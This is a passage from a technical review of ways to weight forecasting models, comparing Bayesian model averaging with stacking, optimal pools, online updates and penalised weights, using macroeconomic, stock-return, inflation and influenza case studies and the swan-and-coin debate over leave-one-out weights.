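BMA is convenient when data arrive continuously, because each new observation only requires multiplying the old weights by the latest densities. An optimal pool normally requires a new optimisation over the whole record. Waxman and colleagues found a method that needs less computation, after noticing that the problem is identical to one in finance. An investor divides money among K shares, restores the same proportions every day, and wants to maximise the log of final wealth. If each model is a share, and its density for the latest observation is the factor by which the share's value changed, log wealth equals the pool's log score.

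This lets forecasters use algorithms designed for investors. Let rₖ be model k's density for the latest observation divided by the pool's density. Three possible updates are:

- BMA: new wₖ = wₖrₖ
- Soft-Bayes: new wₖ = wₖ(1 − η + ηrₖ)
- Exponentiated gradient: new wₖ ∝ wₖ exp(ηrₖ)

The learning rate η is a small number such as 0.01. Suppose two models have equal weights and assign densities of 0.3 and 0.1 to the outcome. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, so BMA moves the better model's weight from 0.5 to 0.75. With η = 0.01, the other two rules move it to about 0.5025.

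These rules can keep several models in use partly because they take small steps. Another reason is that, at the best pool, the average of rₖ is 1 for every model with a positive weight, so the updates cancel out over time. BMA's updates generally don't cancel out, because they depend on log rₖ instead.

Some of these algorithms have guarantees that hold for any sequence of data. For example, over T forecasts, the total score of Soft-Bayes falls behind that of the best fixed weights by an amount that grows only like √T, so the average shortfall per forecast shrinks towards zero.

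Online stacking can beat even the best fixed weights when conditions change. Waxman and colleagues combined five models on data from a robot arm whose inputs shifted over time. The average log score was 0.61 for BMA, 0.69 for dynamic model averaging and 0.66 for the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. A version of online stacking that gradually discounts old data scored 0.73, but another version, which uses exponentiated gradient, scored only 0.56.

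They also suggest a hedge for forecasters who don't know whether one of their models is true. The forecaster runs BMA and online stacking side by side, then applies BMA to the two combined forecasts. The inequality that limits BMA's losses against its best model applies here too, so the result's total log score over the whole record is at most only log 2, or 0.69, below that of the better method.

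*Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) describes a related method for data that vary over space and time. The method recalculates the weights at every step from one-step-ahead densities.

### Adding a penalty to stacking

Another way to stabilise the weights is to pull them towards a safe choice. Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization Using a Gibbs Posterior*, put a prior π(w) on the weights and update it with the pool's score instead of a likelihood:

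p(w | data) ∝ π(w) exp[−ηnS(w)].

S(w) is the pool's average score, with lower values better, and η sets how much the data count relative to the prior. A distribution built from a loss instead of a probability model is called a Gibbs posterior. Wadsworth and Niemi use its mean as the weights. They score forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome and is less sensitive than the log score to outcomes to which the forecast gave almost no probability.

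One test of the method used 3,000 simulated epidemics and combined four models that forecast infections one week ahead. With a prior that treated all sets of weights as equally likely, the method had no clear advantage. With a prior concentrated near equal weights, where each weight had a standard deviation of about 0.03, it had better average scores than BMA and plain equal weights in most weeks. But the weaker prior had better median scores, which suggests that the stronger prior helped mainly by avoiding occasional very bad forecasts.

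Vassend's divergence-based weights penalise models that overfit. The analyst fits each model to all the data and measures its optimism, oₖ, which is the amount by which its log score on those data exceeds its cross-validated score. The weights minimise

Σₖ wₖ log wₖ + Σₖ wₖoₖ − Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y, Mₖ).

The first term favours equal weights, but it matters less as the data accumulate because it doesn't grow with n. The middle term penalises each model for how much its in-sample fit overstates its forecast accuracy, and the last term favours a pool that fits well. Moving the log inside the last sum, so that it applies to each model separately, would turn the solution into pseudo-BMA weights.

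For the coin, this method gives model B a weight of 0.47 after 7 heads in 10 tosses and 0.86 after 70 in 100, so it is more cautious than stacking. Vassend also compared the methods on 12 public datasets, using six machine-learning models, including random forests and logistic regression. The table shows some of the results as negative log scores, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Observations | Divergence-based | Stacking | Pseudo-BMA type |
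|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer | 65 | 0.270 | 0.287 | 0.272 |
| Fertility | 99 | 0.275 | 0.286 | 0.283 |
| German credit | 999 | 0.481 | 0.483 | 0.495 |
| Income | 30,161 | 0.326 | 0.321 | 0.345 |
| Mean of all 12 | – | 0.337 | 0.341 | 0.344 |

The new method had the best or joint-best score on nine datasets. Its advantage over stacking was clearest with fewer than 100 observations and mostly tiny with more. In a separate simulation, its weights varied less from sample to sample than those of the other two methods.

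### Mixing parameter values within one model

The same problem exists within a single model. If no parameter value is right, the ordinary posterior concentrates on the best one as the data accumulate, even though a mixture of values might forecast better. In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) propose a posterior that does not concentrate on a single value in this case.

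They start from the identity that splits the log marginal likelihood into fit minus learning. The ordinary posterior is the distribution Q over parameter values that maximises

∫ Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) − KL(Q, prior).

This averages the log scores of separate parameter values. The predictively oriented posterior scores the averaged forecast instead:

Σᵢ log ∫ p(yᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) − KL(Q, prior).

If half the data come from N(−2, 1) and half from N(2, 1), the ordinary posterior for the model N(θ, 1) concentrates at 0, where there are few observations. The new posterior approaches an equal split between −2 and 2, which reproduces the true distribution. If the data come from N(0, 1), both posteriors concentrate at 0.

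McLatchie and colleagues proved that in large samples, the new method's forecasts have a smaller expected divergence from the truth whenever some mixture of parameter values forecasts better than any one value. If the model is true, the new method can be slightly worse, but the gap shrinks at least as fast as log n/√n, up to a constant. The proofs assume independent data and use a version of the method that gives the data less influence relative to the prior than the formula above does.

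They also tried it on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, using brightness measurements to predict redshift, which indicates distance. A few objects have much higher redshifts than the rest, and a standard Bayesian regression was overconfident about these extremes. The new posterior gave more accurate intervals and a better log score.

Computation is the main obstacle. The posterior has no simple formula, and each new observation requires recalculating it from all the data. The original algorithm moves a large set of interacting parameter values at once and needs careful tuning. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximation that works with a much wider range of standard sampling algorithms.

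### Models written by a language model

Large Language Bayes uses a language model to write many candidate statistical models from a description of a problem, then combines them with BMA. Because there is no reason to expect any candidate to be true, *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) replaces the BMA weights with stacking weights. It uses an approximate lower bound for the leave-one-out densities and adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards those of BMA.

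They tested this on expected annual losses from hurricanes, floods and wildfires in US counties. The language model wrote 250 candidate programs for each hazard. The programs that ran were trained on data from 20 counties and then forecast losses in 10 others.

| Hazard | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | BMA's log score | Stacking's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
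| Flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Stacking gave completely different weights from BMA, but the forecasts were about equally good. For hurricanes, stacking moved nearly all the weight to models that had received almost none under BMA. Bhide and colleagues regard the more even weights as a better representation of uncertainty, but they didn't test whether the forecasts were better calibrated. The stacking weights are probably very uncertain, because there were 20 observations for choosing among so many models.

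## How have the weights performed on real forecasts?

Macroeconomics is a hard test for BMA weights because its models differ greatly and economists generally accept that none of them is true. In their article on misspecified models, Geweke and Amisano forecast seven quarterly US series: growth in consumption, investment, output and real wages, plus hours worked, inflation and the federal funds rate (the short-term interest rate that the central bank steers).

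Geweke and Amisano used three kinds of model that are common in central banks. The first was Smets and Wouters's model of the US economy, which relies heavily on economic theory. The second was a vector autoregression using the last four values of each series. The third was a dynamic factor model, which adds five series, such as share prices and unemployment, to the seven in the other models and assumes that three common factors account for most of the movement in all 12. Geweke and Amisano scored every model on the same seven series, so the extra data did not distort the comparison.

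For each of the 179 quarters from early 1966 to September 2010, they estimated the models on earlier data only and recorded the density each one gave to the outcome. The table shows the average log scores.

| Forecast | 1966–2010 | 1966–84 | 1985–2007 | 2008–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smets and Wouters's model | −6.1866 | −7.3596 | −4.7604 | −8.9153 |
| Vector autoregression | −6.2945 | −8.0163 | −4.4767 | −8.9459 |
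| Factor model | −6.1065 | −7.1169 | −4.8089 | −9.0647 |
| Best fixed weights, chosen in hindsight | −5.8008 | −6.8178 | −4.3879 | −8.6498 |
| Equal weights | −5.8028 | −6.8530 | −4.4933 | −8.6604 |

The factor model was the best single model over the whole period. It led Smets and Wouters's model by only 0.08 per quarter, but this adds up to 14.3, or odds of about 1.7 million to 1. BMA gave the factor model nearly all the weight from the early 1970s on.

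Equal weights scored 0.304 more per quarter than the factor model, so the density they gave to the outcome was typically about 35% higher. The best fixed weights added only another 0.002, and nobody could have used them at the time because they depend on the whole record, whereas equal weights were available from the first quarter.

### Kept on past form

The factor model had the worst score of the three models in 1985–2007, a period of unusually steady growth and inflation, but BMA gave it nearly all the weight throughout. *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models* (Amisano and Geweke, 2012) extended the data to the end of 2011 and reported enough detail to show how much this weighting reduced forecast accuracy.

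Over the 184 quarters, BMA had a total log score of −1084.96, compared with −1083.86 for the factor model and −1036.72 for equal weights. BMA scored 1.10 lower than the factor model, which is log 3, the largest gap that BMA's guarantee allows with three models. It still scored 48 log units lower than equal weights, which do not depend on the data.

By the end of 1984, the vector autoregression was 68 log units behind the factor model. Over the next 23 years it forecast better than the factor model and gained 27 log units. It was still 41 behind when the financial crisis began, so its BMA weight was still negligible.

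Amisano and Geweke also calculated what would have happened if BMA had restarted with equal weights at the beginning of each period. They did the same for an optimal pool whose weights they re-estimated every quarter from past forecasts.

| Period | Best single model | BMA | Re-estimated pool | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–84 | −540.66 | −541.75 | −529.97 | −526.06 |
| 1985–2007 | −410.87 | −411.97 | −407.58 | −411.36 |
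| 2008–11 | −100.75 | −101.68 | −104.73 | −99.30 |
| Total with restarts | −1052.28 | −1055.40 | −1042.28 | −1036.72 |
| Total without restarts | −1083.86 | −1084.96 | −1043.41 | −1036.72 |

Restarting BMA reduces its deficit against equal weights from 48 log units to 19, so about 60% of it came from retaining old evidence. This is a generous estimate of what discounting old evidence could achieve, because the restart dates were chosen with hindsight. In 1985–2007, the restarted BMA was almost level with equal weights.

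The other 19 log units were lost by relying on one model at a time instead of combining them. Even a forecaster who knew in advance which model would be best in each period, and used only that one, would have finished 16 log units behind equal weights. Most of this loss came before 1985, when no single model did nearly as well as the three together.

Amisano and Geweke estimated the models only on earlier quarters, but they used the revised figures available in February 2012, so these forecasts were not quite real-time. They doubt that using the original figures would change the main findings. All the forecasts were for one quarter ahead, so the results provide little evidence about longer horizons.

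### Good weights or merely positive ones

Equal weights did well in this study partly because the best fixed weights were nearly equal: 0.32 for the factor model, 0.30 for Smets and Wouters's model and 0.38 for the vector autoregression. Choosing those weights in hindsight would have improved on equal weights by only 0.14 log units in 46 years. Re-estimating the weights every quarter did 6.8 log units worse than the best fixed weights. Ordinary estimation error can explain most of that gap, because the formula given earlier for the loss from estimating weights, (K − 1)/(2n) per forecast, adds up to 5.8 log units for three models over 184 quarters.

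The re-estimated pool still beat BMA by 42 log units, so most of the available gain came from keeping all three models in use, and the exact weights mattered much less. Amisano and Geweke note that a pool's score is not very sensitive to its weights until some of them approach zero. Even an equal-weighted pool of the two models that BMA discarded, without the factor model, scored about 15 log units more than BMA.

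Precise weights mattered more in 1985–2007. The best fixed weights for that period were 0.89 for the vector autoregression, 0.11 for the factor model and zero for Smets and Wouters's model, and they would have beaten equal weights by 8.7. The re-estimated pool, restarted in 1985, beat equal weights by 3.8. Equal weights also benefited from Amisano and Geweke's choice of three established types of model, because no really bad model lowered the average.

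The factor model had taken the lead because it forecast best during shocks. In the 50 quarters that were hardest for the three models to predict, it scored about as well as the equal-weighted pool. Its entire shortfall of 47 log units against the pool came from the other 134 quarters, which were quieter. The vector autoregression tended to do better in those quarters, but BMA still used the factor model.

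These results are not evidence against Bayesian averaging over the parameters of a single model. Amisano and Geweke compared full Bayesian forecasts with forecasts that used only the most probable parameter values. Averaging over the posterior raised the total score by 31 for Smets and Wouters's model, 51 for the factor model and 143 for the vector autoregression, which has by far the most parameters. The average gain was 75, compared with 64 for switching from a single model to equal weights.

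### Daily share returns

Geweke and Amisano had found the same pattern in their earlier study of optimal pools, which used far more data. They forecast the daily return on the S&P 500 share index 7,324 times between December 1976 and December 2005, using six models, most of which allowed volatility to change over time. In a GARCH model, for example, today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and yesterday's squared return.

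The best single model was a GARCH model with heavy-tailed errors. The second best, a Markov mixture in which the market switches between hidden states, scored 19 log units less, which corresponds to odds of about 180 million to 1 in favor of the GARCH model. Geweke and Amisano inferred from this that BMA would give the GARCH model almost all the weight, but they did not run BMA. Their scores are not exact marginal likelihoods, because they re-estimated each model on a moving window of 1,250 trading days and plugged in maximum-likelihood estimates for three of the models.

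The best pool of two models combined the Markov mixture with EGARCH, another volatility model. It beat the best single model, the heavy-tailed one, by 37 log units, although on their own the Markov mixture and EGARCH scored 19 and 232 log units below that model. Geweke and Amisano chose the pool's weights in hindsight, but for any pair of models, re-estimating the weights every day from past forecasts lowered the score by at most about 3 log units. Choosing the pair itself in advance would have been harder.

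With all six models available and the weights re-estimated daily, the pool scored −9267.82, higher than any single model or any pool of two. This is a fair real-time result. An equal-weighted pool of three models scored slightly higher, at −9265.62, but those three were the ones with positive weights in the best hindsight pool, so a forecaster in 1976 would not have known to choose them. Equal weights on all six would have been a harder test, since one of them, a normal distribution with constant variance, scored 1,253 log units below the best model.

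The hindsight pool also shows that a model's weight is a poor guide to its usefulness. Removing the heavy-tailed model, which had the largest of the three weights, lowered the pool's score by 15.5, while removing the Markov mixture, which had the smallest, lowered it by 31.3.

The pool's gain of 37 log units in the share-return study is spread over 40 times as many forecasts as the gain of 48 in the macroeconomic study. The average gain was 0.005 per day, compared with 0.26 per quarter in the macroeconomic study, so the pool's density for the actual return was typically only half a per cent higher than the best single model's. The share-return study is strong evidence that the best single model was not true, but weaker evidence that using it would have cost an investor much.

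### Forecasts that should be added, not averaged

A group of economists centred on Erasmus University Rotterdam tested BMA on point forecasts, which they judged by squared error. *Predictive gains from forecast combinations using time varying model weights* (Ravazzolo, van Dijk and Verbeek, 2007) reports simulations in which two predictors affected the outcome and each of two models used only one of them. The table shows the mean squared errors for different correlations between the predictors. The last column is for weights estimated by regressing past outcomes on past forecasts. The correct model, which used both predictors, had an error of 0.58.

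| Correlation | Better single model | BMA | Equal weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

As Ravazzolo and colleagues conclude, BMA performs poorly when the forecasts have little correlation, but equal weights did even worse, and the reason has little to do with marginal likelihoods. In the first row, the outcome is 1 + 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂ plus noise. The first model's forecast is about 1.3 + 0.7x₁ and the second's is about 1.7 + 0.3x₂. The best combination adds the two forecasts and subtracts 2, which recovers the correct formula. A weighted average cannot do this because its weights add up to one, which shrinks each predictor's effect. The regression weights don't have to add up to one.

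The best possible weighted average in this example gives the first model a weight of 0.84 and has a mean squared error of 0.73, close to BMA's 0.76. Ravazzolo and colleagues attribute BMA's preference for the first model to a computational problem with un-normalised marginal likelihoods, but the models' error variances are enough to explain it. These are about 0.76 and 1.56, which over 240 observations gives the first model a log-likelihood advantage of about 86.

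BMA has a more serious problem when the process changes. In another simulation, the two predictors swapped importance just as the forecasting period began. BMA stayed with the model that had been better before the swap, and its error was 1.70, compared with 1.11 for equal weights and 0.74 for regression weights that could drift over time.

The differences were much smaller on real data. Ravazzolo and colleagues forecast monthly S&P 500 returns, minus the Treasury bill rate, for the ten years from 1996. One model used 11 financial and economic indicators, and the other only distinguished November to April from the rest of the year. The mean squared error was 20.33 for BMA, 20.55 for equal weights and 19.83 for the best method, a Bayesian version of the drifting weights. The calendar model alone had an error of 20.04, lower than both BMA and equal weights. With only 120 forecasts of something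 so hard to predict, these gaps are too small to rank the methods with confidence.

Hoogerheide, Kleijn and colleagues (2009), in *Forecast Accuracy and Economic Gains from Bayesian Model Averaging*, continued this work with a version of BMA based on the conditional marginal likelihood. For share returns between 1987 and 2008, its typical forecast error was 4.500, against 4.485 for weights that could shift occasionally. Investment performance differed much more. The Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns) was 0.108 with BMA and 0.380 with the shifting weights. An investor using the shifting weights held more shares in good times and cut back sharply in 2001–03 and from late 2007, so the result depends heavily on those two market falls.

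They also forecast US economic growth in 115 quarters from 1980 to 2008, combining six simple time-series models, and here BMA did best.

| Method | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| BMA | 0.718 |
| Weights that shift occasionally | 0.727 |
| Best single model | 0.730 |
| Weights that drift continuously | 0.757 |
| Constant regression weights | 0.829 |

Estimating seven regression coefficients, one for each model and a constant, probably added more forecast error than the extra flexibility removed. BMA has no such coefficients to estimate. The study did not include equal weights, the simplest alternative, so it doesn't show whether BMA would have beaten them.

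### Inflation forecasts in which BMA won

The best evidence in favour of BMA comes from *Forecasting U.S. Inflation by Bayesian Model Averaging* (Wright, 2003). Earlier research had found that a plain average of many small models gave the best inflation forecasts. Wright thought it odd that equal weights should always be best, and gave a counterexample. Suppose a forecaster with three forecasts averages the first two and adds the result to the list as a fourth. Equal weights on the four forecasts now imply weights of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25 on the original three, so equal weighting can't be right for both lists.

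Wright combined 93 regressions, each forecasting inflation from past inflation and one other variable, such as unemployment or a share index. The forecasts ran from 1971 to 2003. BMA nearly always had a lower mean squared error than equal weights, for four measures of inflation and in both halves of the period. For consumer prices four quarters ahead, equal weights reduced the error by 20% compared with a simple autoregression and BMA reduced it by 25.5%, so BMA's error was about 7% lower than that of equal weights. The published version, *Forecasting US inflation by Bayesian model averaging* (Wright, 2009), reports that BMA is "generally" more accurate.

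The prior explains much of this success. Wright used a g-prior and tried values of g (φ in the paper) between 0.5 and 20. The usual defaults are far higher, at or above the number of observations. Each model's forecast came from ordinary least squares, so the prior affected only the weights. With g at zero, all marginal likelihoods would be equal and BMA would give equal weights. Wright also scaled down the evidence for longer horizons, because forecasts for overlapping periods don't provide independent information.

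Suppose that there are 100 observations, and that one regression accounts for 50% of the sum of squares and another for 55%. Wright's formula gives these odds in favour of the second regression:

| g | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 41 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 117 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 174 | 3.6 |

Wright got the best overall results with g at 2 or 5. BMA did worse than equal weights only at short horizons with a high g, which is where this formula makes the weights most uneven. Wright's BMA was therefore a compromise that moved some weight away from the less useful predictors but kept many models in use. Wright describes the prior as a pragmatic device against overfitting rather than a belief about inflation, and says the assumption that one of the models is true may be a "useful fiction".

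Nobody in 1971 could have known that 2 and 5 would be good values, so the 25.5% is somewhat optimistic. The comparison with equal weights is more reliable, because BMA did better at most of the values tried. Most of the 93 predictors also came from revised data, so Wright repeated the test with 23 asset prices, which are never revised. BMA again did better than equal weights, although both improved less on the autoregression.

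Wright's study and the macroeconomic one contradict each other less than they seem to. Wright combined many similar regressions using deliberately mild weights and judged only the point forecasts, whereas Amisano and Geweke combined three very different models using ordinary BMA weights and judged whole distributions. Squared error can't detect a forecast distribution that is too narrow, which is one of the main ways relying on a single model can fail.

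### Direction of the stock market

In *Does a Bayesian approach generate robust forecasts?*, Tsai, Wang and Zhu (2009) used another measure, the share of months in which a method correctly forecast whether US shares would rise or fall. Their data ran from 1954 to 2005, and they combined all 4,096 possible regressions on 12 predictors. They approximated the BMA weights with the BIC and compared them with weights obtained by estimating the models on the first half of each sample and scoring them on the second half.

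| Years of data used | Single model with the best BIC | BIC weights | Held-out weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57.0% | 62.0% | 62.6% |
| 5 | 54.8% | 62.6% | 62.4% |
| 8 | 53.0% | 60.5% | 61.1% |

Both kinds of averaging beat the single model by almost the same margin. With at most 96 months of data and thousands of overlapping regressions, the BIC weights had probably not yet concentrated on a few models, so this was a favourable setting for BMA. Tsai and colleagues did not report how often a forecaster would have been right by always predicting a rise, which is a serious omission because shares rise in most months. Despite the better hit rates, an investor who used these forecasts to move between shares and government bonds did not earn significantly more with either kind of averaging than with the single model.

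### Influenza in 2023–24

Every winter, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collects forecasts of influenza hospital admissions from many research teams in a project called FluSight. Its official forecast combines all of them. In 2023–24, combined forecasts largely did better than individual ones.

Wadsworth and Niemi tested their version of stacking on that season's forecasts, and it often beat both model averaging and equal weights. Their method scored the pool as a whole, used a prior to steady the weights and discounted old forecasts by 2% a week, so a forecast from ten weeks earlier counted for 82% as much as the latest one. The overall result does not show how much each of these remedies contributed, and it covers a single season. It does show that estimated weights can beat equal weights even with a short record, which the re-estimated pool in the macroeconomic study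 failed to do over 46 years.

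## When are marginal-likelihood weights a good choice?

In the macroeconomic study, BMA scored 48 log units below equal weights but only 1.10 below the best single model. The second gap could not have been much larger, because when K models start with equal prior weights, BMA's total log score can never fall more than log K below the best model's, regardless of the data or how wrong the models are.

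### A limit on losses

BMA's probability for the whole record is, as before, an average of the models' marginal likelihoods. If Pₖ is the marginal likelihood of model k and the prior weights are equal,

p_BMA(y) = (P₁ + … + P_K) / K.

This average can't be larger than the largest marginal likelihood, P_best. It also can't be smaller than P_best / K, because none of the other terms in the sum is negative. In logarithms,

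log P_best − log K ≤ log p_BMA(y) ≤ log P_best.

*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) gives this short proof, which requires no assumptions about how the data arose. The limit is 0.69 for two models, 1.10 for three and 13.2 for the 524,288 regressions in Kaplan's example. These are totals for the whole record, so 1.10 over 184 quarters is 0.006 per quarter. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) also derives the version for unequal prior weights, under which a model that starts with a weight of 1% can finish at most 4.6 ahead of BMA.

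The forecasts can come from any source, not just Bayesian models. *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) traces the method back to DeSantis and colleagues and notes that the forecasters it combines need not follow any particular strategy. A bank could use it to weight the published probabilities of its own economists.

Equal weights offer much weaker protection. An equal-weighted pool's density is at least 1/K of the best model's on each forecast, so the pool can lose up to log K to that model each time. Suppose 99 of the 100 models on a list keep giving almost no probability to what happens. The equal-weighted pool then loses about 4.6 to the best model on every forecast, while BMA loses at most 4.6 in total. BMA is therefore a good choice for a long, unchecked list if one model on it is likely to be much better than the rest.

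The guarantee is less useful when only the later part of the record matters, because the limit from any date onwards depends on the weights at that date. If a model's weight has fallen to e⁻⁴⁰, BMA can score up to 40 log units worse than that model from then on. Waxman and colleagues also warn that rounding can turn a tiny weight into exactly zero, after which it never recovers, although storing the logarithms of the weights avoids this.

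### Why a pool can still win easily

The right-hand side of the inequality shows that BMA's total score never exceeds that of the best single model. A pool can score higher than the best single model, so the guarantee doesn't limit how far BMA's score can fall below a pool's.

Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails. Model A always gives heads a probability of 0.9, and model B gives it 0.1. Each model does well on half the tosses and badly on the other half, so each has a total log score of −120.4 over 100 tosses. An equal-weighted pool forecasts heads with probability 0.5 and scores −69.3.

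BMA also starts with equal weights and gives the first head a probability of 0.5. That head raises A's weight to 0.9, so BMA gives heads a probability of 0.82, but the next toss is a tail. The tail makes the weights equal again, and the pattern repeats. BMA's total is −120.4, the same as the best single model's and 51 below the pool's.

### A true model on the list

If one of the candidates is the true distribution, no mixture of them has a lower expected loss. The expected extra loss of each BMA forecast over the true one is then a Kullback-Leibler divergence, so it is never negative. By the guarantee, these extra losses add up to at most log K, however many forecasts there are, so they must shrink towards zero. Hutter proves in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* that BMA's forecasts converge to the true ones in this case, and derives the rate.

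Equal weights don't improve as data accumulate. If the data come from N(3, 1), an equal-weighted pool of N(3, 1) and N(4, 1) has an expected loss of about 0.11 per forecast. Over 100 forecasts, its expected loss is about 11, while BMA's is at most 0.69.

BMA's advantage is clearest when the true model is also quick to learn, unlike the nine-term Fourier model described earlier.

### How strongly should the data favour a simple model?

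Psychologists often want to know whether a simple law holds, for example that a treatment has no effect. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, object that leave-one-out cross-validation gives such laws too little support, even when unlimited data fit them perfectly.

The first example is a general law like "all swans are white". The law sets the probability that a swan is white to 1, while the alternative puts a uniform prior on that probability. After n swans, all white, the marginal likelihood is 1 for the law and 1/(n + 1) for the alternative, so the Bayes factor in favor of the law is n + 1, which grows without limit.

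Leave-one-out cross-validation trains the alternative on n − 1 swans, and the alternative then gives the held-out swan a probability of n/(n + 1) of being white. The alternative's total log score is n log[n/(n + 1)], which approaches −1 as n grows. The law's total is 0. Gronau and Wagenmakers converted these totals into pseudo-BMA weights, under which the law's weight can never exceed e/(1 + e), or 0.731. The table gives the law's weight under three methods, with equal prior probabilities for BMA.

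| White swans seen | BMA | Pseudo-BMA | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.692 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.722 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.730 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.731 | 1 |

The limit also depends on the prior. Under a prior that favours probabilities near 0 and 1, the law's weight falls towards 0.622 as more white swans appear. Each new white swan supports the law, but it also brings the alternative's forecast closer to the law's.

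Gronau and Wagenmakers found the same limit of 0.731 for a coin that lands heads exactly half the time and for normal data with an average of exactly 0. For 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, BMA gives the fair-coin model a weight of 0.96 and pseudo-BMA gives it 0.73. They attribute the lower pseudo-BMA weight to the training data, which help only the model with a parameter to estimate.

In *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian Leave-one-out Cross-Validation for Model Selection"*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) reply that they don't recommend these weights and prefer stacking, which gives the law a weight of 1. Every white swan is more probable under the law, so any weight on the alternative lowers the pool's score. Their other suggestion, pseudo-BMA+, makes no difference here because all the held-out scores are equal.

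They also question the set-up, because cross-validation is mainly for cases in which no candidate is true, and they think real problems are nearly always like that. In these examples the two models end up making almost the same forecasts, so a forecaster hardly needs to choose. They would usually keep the more flexible model, to avoid understating the uncertainty. They warn that BMA can do worse than leave-one-out methods in small and moderate samples even if one model is true.

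Vehtari and colleagues do accept that cross-validation scores are too noisy to separate models that differ only slightly, and that the problem gets worse when there are many such models. They describe this as a drawback of not trusting any model to describe future data.

In *Rejoinder*, Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019) also criticize stacking. They ask whether seeing two white swans should be enough to establish that all swans are white. They also compare three models of a coin, in which the probability of heads is below 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.75, or above 0.75. After 10 heads in 20 tosses, BMA gives the middle model a weight of 0.99. Stacking gives it 0 and splits the weight equally between the other two, although both methods forecast heads with a probability of about 0.5.

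Leaving out one toss at a time causes this odd result. If the analyst leaves out a head, the remaining tosses include nine heads and ten tails, so the middle model leans slightly towards tails. It gives the held-out head a probability of 0.479, while the average of the other two models gives it 0.498. Gronau and Wagenmakers accept that stacking may be useful for prediction, but they want to find out which theory is most plausible.

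They also argue that the distinction between a parameter and a model is arbitrary. With the right prior weights, BMA over the three ranges gives exactly the same forecasts as one model with a uniform prior from 0 to 1, but stacking treats the two descriptions differently. They add that anyone who refuses to put probabilities on false models should also refuse to put them on parameter values, since no value will be exactly right either.

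The dispute over the weights hardly matters for forecasting in the fair-coin example, but it does in the swan example. After 100 white swans, the probability that the next one is not white is about 0.0026 under pseudo-BMA, 0.0001 under BMA and exactly 0 under stacking, so a single black swan would give the stacked forecast a log score of minus infinity. Vehtari and colleagues themselves warn that leave-one-out methods are unreliable near such extremes, because they assume that future data will resemble the data already seen. BMA seems the better choice here if the analyst can defend the prior, and also when the question is which theory is right.

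### Choosing a prior for many coefficients

Marginal likelihoods have a better record when analysts use them to tune one family of models, such as vector autoregressions. A vector autoregression with seven series and four past values of each has 29 coefficients per equation, including the constant, or 203 in total. A quarterly dataset may have fewer than 200 dates, so estimates without an informative prior are very noisy.

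Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2015), in *Prior Selection for Vector Autoregressions*, study how informative the prior should be. The prior pulls the coefficients towards those of a simple benchmark, such as a model that predicts each series will stay at its latest value. They treat the strength of this pull as an unknown parameter and infer it from the data, so a setting gets more support when it gives the model a higher marginal likelihood. They report that the method forecasts about as well as factor models, which are known to forecast macroeconomic data well.

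A simplified case shows why this works. Suppose there are d coefficients, measured as deviations from the benchmark, and each estimate has the same standard error s. The prior on each true deviation is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The estimates then have variance τ² + s² under the model. If B is the average squared estimate, the log marginal likelihood is, apart from a constant,

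−(d/2) × [log(τ² + s²) + B/(τ² + s²)].

The marginal likelihood is highest when τ² = B − s², provided B is larger than s². The variance attributed to real effects, τ², is then the variance of the estimates minus the variance expected from noise alone.

Suppose there are 200 coefficients, each with a standard error of 0.1, and the true deviations have a standard deviation of 0.05. B is then 0.0125 on average, and the best τ is 0.05, which matches the true standard deviation.

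| τ | Log marginal likelihood compared with the best | Each estimate multiplied by | Mean squared error per coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −2 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.0020 |
| 0.5 | −208 | 0.96 | 0.0092 |
| 5 | −660 | 1.00 | 0.0100 |

Tuning the prior reduces the mean squared error to a fifth of what it would be with a very wide prior. Between τ = 0.5 and τ = 5, the log marginal likelihood falls by another 452, although the error barely changes. This is the same excessive penalty that distorts BMA weights. It does no harm here because tuning τ only requires the marginal likelihood to peak in the right place. Weighting a vector autoregression against a factor model also requires the height of each model's peak to be meaningful.

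The estimates in a real vector autoregression are correlated and have unequal standard errors, so the formula is more complicated. Tuning works best when many coefficients share one setting, because with a single coefficient, B is the square of one noisy estimate and provides little information about τ.

### When there is too little data to hold out

The marginal likelihood uses every observation both to train a model and to score it, which is valuable when data are scarce. Lotfi and colleagues point out that analysts can also use it to tune many settings at once. They can calculate how it changes with each setting and adjust all the settings together to increase it, whereas cross-validation would require trying an enormous number of combinations.

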